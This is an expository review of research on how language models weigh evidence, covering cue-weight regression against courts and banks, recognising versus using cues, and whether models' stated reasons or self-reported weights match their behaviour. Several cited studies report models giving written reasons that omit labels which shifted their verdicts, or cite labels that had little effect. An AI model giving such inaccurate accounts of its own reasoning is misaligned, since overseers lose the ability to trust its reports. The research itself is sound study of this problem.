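Weller and Barkett asked whether language models weigh evidence as the organisation using them does. Using the same cues, they fitted one equation to the court's decisions and one to each model's, then computed the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights. This is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by the product of the square roots of the two sets' sums of squares. A value of 1 means the weights have the same proportions, and −1 means they have the same proportions but opposite signs.

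Cosine similarity equals matching (G) when the cues are standardised and uncorrelated, but the two can differ when cues are correlated, as speed and altitude are on the training range.

The ten models' similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither price nor general test scores predicted it. Models with weights more similar to the court's agreed with its decisions more often (a correlation of 0.85). This correlation is less certain than its 30 data points suggest, because they come from only ten models, each tested with three prompts. We would also expect such a correlation from the lens model equation, since the court's decisions are the criterion.

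The prompts made a large difference. When Weller and Barkett told GPT-5.4-nano which cues the court weighted heavily, its similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70. In another condition, they told each model how its weights differed from the court's, which is cognitive feedback with a language model as the learner. Claude Haiku 4.5's similarity rose from −0.06 to about 0.70, but Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 0.84 to about 0.50.

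In a second study, five models judged 600 credit applications, and Weller and Barkett compared the models' judgments with a bank's historical ratings. The models were consistent, in that the cues predicted their decisions very well, but their cue weights had little similarity to the bank's (between −0.25 and 0.06). They agreed with the bank in 44 to 54 per cent of cases, about as often as they would have by guessing.

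That standard is doubtful, because the bank's ratings depended partly on applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers. When the researchers described the bank's policy to the models, the average share of weight given to the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share given to foreign-worker status fell for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. The models may have resisted a discriminatory policy, or they may be bad at adopting an unfamiliar one. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet tell from their results which explanation is right.

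### Recognising a cue and using it

A language model can identify a cue correctly but not use it in its judgment. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. In one test, one source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped these records, changed nothing else and measured how much this changed the model's choice. They also asked the model separately which source had the better record.

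The table gives results for four models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show changes in percentage points, and a minus sign indicates only the direction of the change.

| Model | Identified the better source | Swapping the sources' records | Separate instead of shared evidence | Changing the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
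| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All four models could identify which source had been more reliable, but only GPT-6 Sol consistently followed it. An analyst who had described GPT-5.4's judgments would have needed a new description after switching to GPT-6 Sol.

Even for GPT-6 Sol, one number per cue would be misleading. Whether two reports came from the same or separate evidence changed its choices by 0.7 points in this test but by 42.3 points in another arrangement of the evidence. Similarly, the altitude reading in the example aid matters only for fast aircraft.

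Repeating information can also change its weight in a model's judgments. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts after the scenario raised the effect of the sources' records from 1 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points.

The way a cue is labeled matters too. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked four models which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields in the patients' records contained no information about risk, and the researchers labeled the categories in these fields either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Changing these fields moved Qwen3.7-max's choice by 26.8 points with the levels and 10.1 points with the codes. The other three models showed smaller differences in the same direction, though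 one of these differences was too uncertain to exclude zero.

Wu and Xiao generated the patients, so they knew how much each field should count. They also fitted a regression to the same 80 example patients that the models saw. When the fields were useless, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance on them was 24 points and the regression's was zero. When the fields were informative, the model's reliance was 21 points and the regression's was 23. The model's weight hardly changed, but it was badly wrong in the first case and about right in the second. An operator who saw only the weight could not have known whether it was appropriate.

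Regression on a model's answers also can't show what information the model has but fails to use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the lens model to six language models that judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant made these answers worse on average, though it improved answers in a different task, judging whether negated statements were true. An update can therefore change how a model uses a cue without changing whether it detects the cue.

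### The reasons a model gives

An operator could skip the regression and ask the model why it gave its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether such reasons mention what changed the verdict. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each model had to choose the better text in each pair and give a brief reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, then swapped the labels.

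On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when that answer was labelled as dating from 2025 and the second as dating from 1950, but 42 per cent when the dates were reversed. Labels that attributed one answer to an expert and the other to an unknown source produced an 18-point shift. Some of the other shifts were only 3 or 4 points, which could be due to chance with 100 pairs. None of the written reasons mentioned a label.

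A 30-point shift means that the dates decided at least 30 of the 100 pairs, so an acknowledgment rate of zero is far too low. A truthful judge would not have to mention the date every time, since it may have made no difference in the other pairs. The models also had to keep their reasons brief, and the instructions for the factual questions told them to consider correctness and clarity.

The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), used six models and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Despite its title, some models did mention the labels.

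| Model, label and texts | Shift in verdicts (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku, date, stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, date, factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, education, stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, ethnicity, factual answers | −3 | 46% |

In the last row, ethnicity often appeared in the model's written reasons, although swapping the labels hardly changed its verdicts. A written reason can therefore leave out an influential cue or include one that had little effect. Acknowledgment averaged 2 per cent for stories and 10 per cent for factual answers, even though the labels shifted verdicts more for stories.

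These judges are now old, but newer ones still respond to irrelevant cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges twelve bias tests and subtracted the changes in verdict expected by chance. The median for five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7 changed verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

### Asking a model for its weights

An analyst can ask the model more precisely how heavily it weighs each cue. The stated weights can be tested, because each one implies how far the verdict should move when its cue changes. The analyst can compare them with the actual weights, estimated from the model's choices in separate conversations that don't include the stated ones.

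Agreement between a model's reported and estimated weights doesn't by itself show that the model has special access to its own weights. Most people prefer larger flats, so a model could state a sensible weight for size by guessing. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) prevented such guessing by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to random weights. The training data contained 50 five-attribute choices by each of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth choosing a flat, but it never included the weights. The researchers estimated each model's weights from new choices, then asked it to report them.

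They next trained the models to report weights accurately for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested them on 100 new agents whose preferences the models had never learned, so the models used the weights they already had. The table shows the correlation between reported and estimated weights.

| Weights reported | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, by the original model (a guess) | 0.10 | −0.01 |
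| Random weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing weights, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's existing weights, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

If the weights are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 means the reports put two attributes in the right order about two thirds of the time, and 0.75 means about three quarters. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result for people is about 0.80. The models' true accuracy may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because an estimate based on 50 choices has its own error.

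*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model could be producing its reports by retrieving a description stored during training, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", rather than by examining its own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility. An accurate stored description would be just as useful to an operator, provided it stayed accurate when the model's behaviour changed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses the same kind of trained preferences and compares the intended, actual and reported weights.

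Models without special training give less impressive reports. Freedman and Toni asked each model to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice. The answer matched the most influential attribute in the fitted equation 61 per cent of the time. This figure is less impressive than it seems, because the chosen option was often better on only one or two attributes. If the three levels were equally common, picking at random among the attributes that favoured the chosen option would produce a match roughly half the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, but such attributes rarely had the most influence in the equations either.

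A mismatch between stated and estimated weights doesn't prove that the model's account is false. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, list several possible causes of such mismatches in people: the judge may lack insight, be inconsistent, or have in mind a different attribute from the one the analyst measured. They compared the stated priorities of 1,396 people with their ratings of chatbots' answers. People who gave an attribute high priority favoured answers from models that others perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a computed measure of it, such as a formula applied to the words.

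The same thing could happen with a language model. Suppose it reports that it rewards clarity, and the analyst uses short sentences as his measure of clarity. If the model instead responds to well-ordered arguments, his regression will give "clarity" little weight, and he may wrongly conclude that the report was false. He can check by improving the order of the arguments in some texts without shortening the sentences, then seeing whether the scores rise. He can also run the model several times on the same texts to see whether inconsistent scoring explains the low weight. A model's stated reasons can therefore suggest cues that the analyst hadn't thought to include, even when he doesn't trust those reasons as an explanation.

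Weller and Barkett report that Claude labelled foreign-worker status a high-weight factor in 56.8 per cent of credit cases, while the fitted equations gave it a small share of the weight. They treat this as a gap between Claude's stated reasoning and its behaviour. But a label for one case isn't directly comparable to a standardised weight over hundreds of cases, especially if the cue rarely varies.

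### Have users seen these weights?

No study appears to have shown people a language model's regression weights and then measured whether their own judgments improved. The existing studies either analyse the model without involving its users or show people a different kind of explanation.

The closest work is probably *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025). It uses rules with a "because" and a "despite" to summarise how a model screens text for harm, such as "harmful because of a weapon-making request, despite the video game context". On seven test sets, the rules reproduced 71 to 98 per cent of one model's verdicts. People who used the rules gained only marginally in understanding and satisfaction.

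*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a model's written explanations. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about trust with and without the explanations, which improved accuracy by 29 per cent and confidence by 25 per cent. However, a step-by-step explanation usually reveals the model's answer, so the volunteers may have done better by copying it. The result also does not show whether they could tell when the model was wrong.

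Explanations of this kind may lead people to rely less on their own knowledge. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) concerns hiring decisions in which the model received two cues, education and experience, each scored from 1 to 5. As the title indicates, people who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. An officer who has heard the pilot's voice might likewise give the voice less weight after reading a fluent explanation based only on the radio operator's notes.
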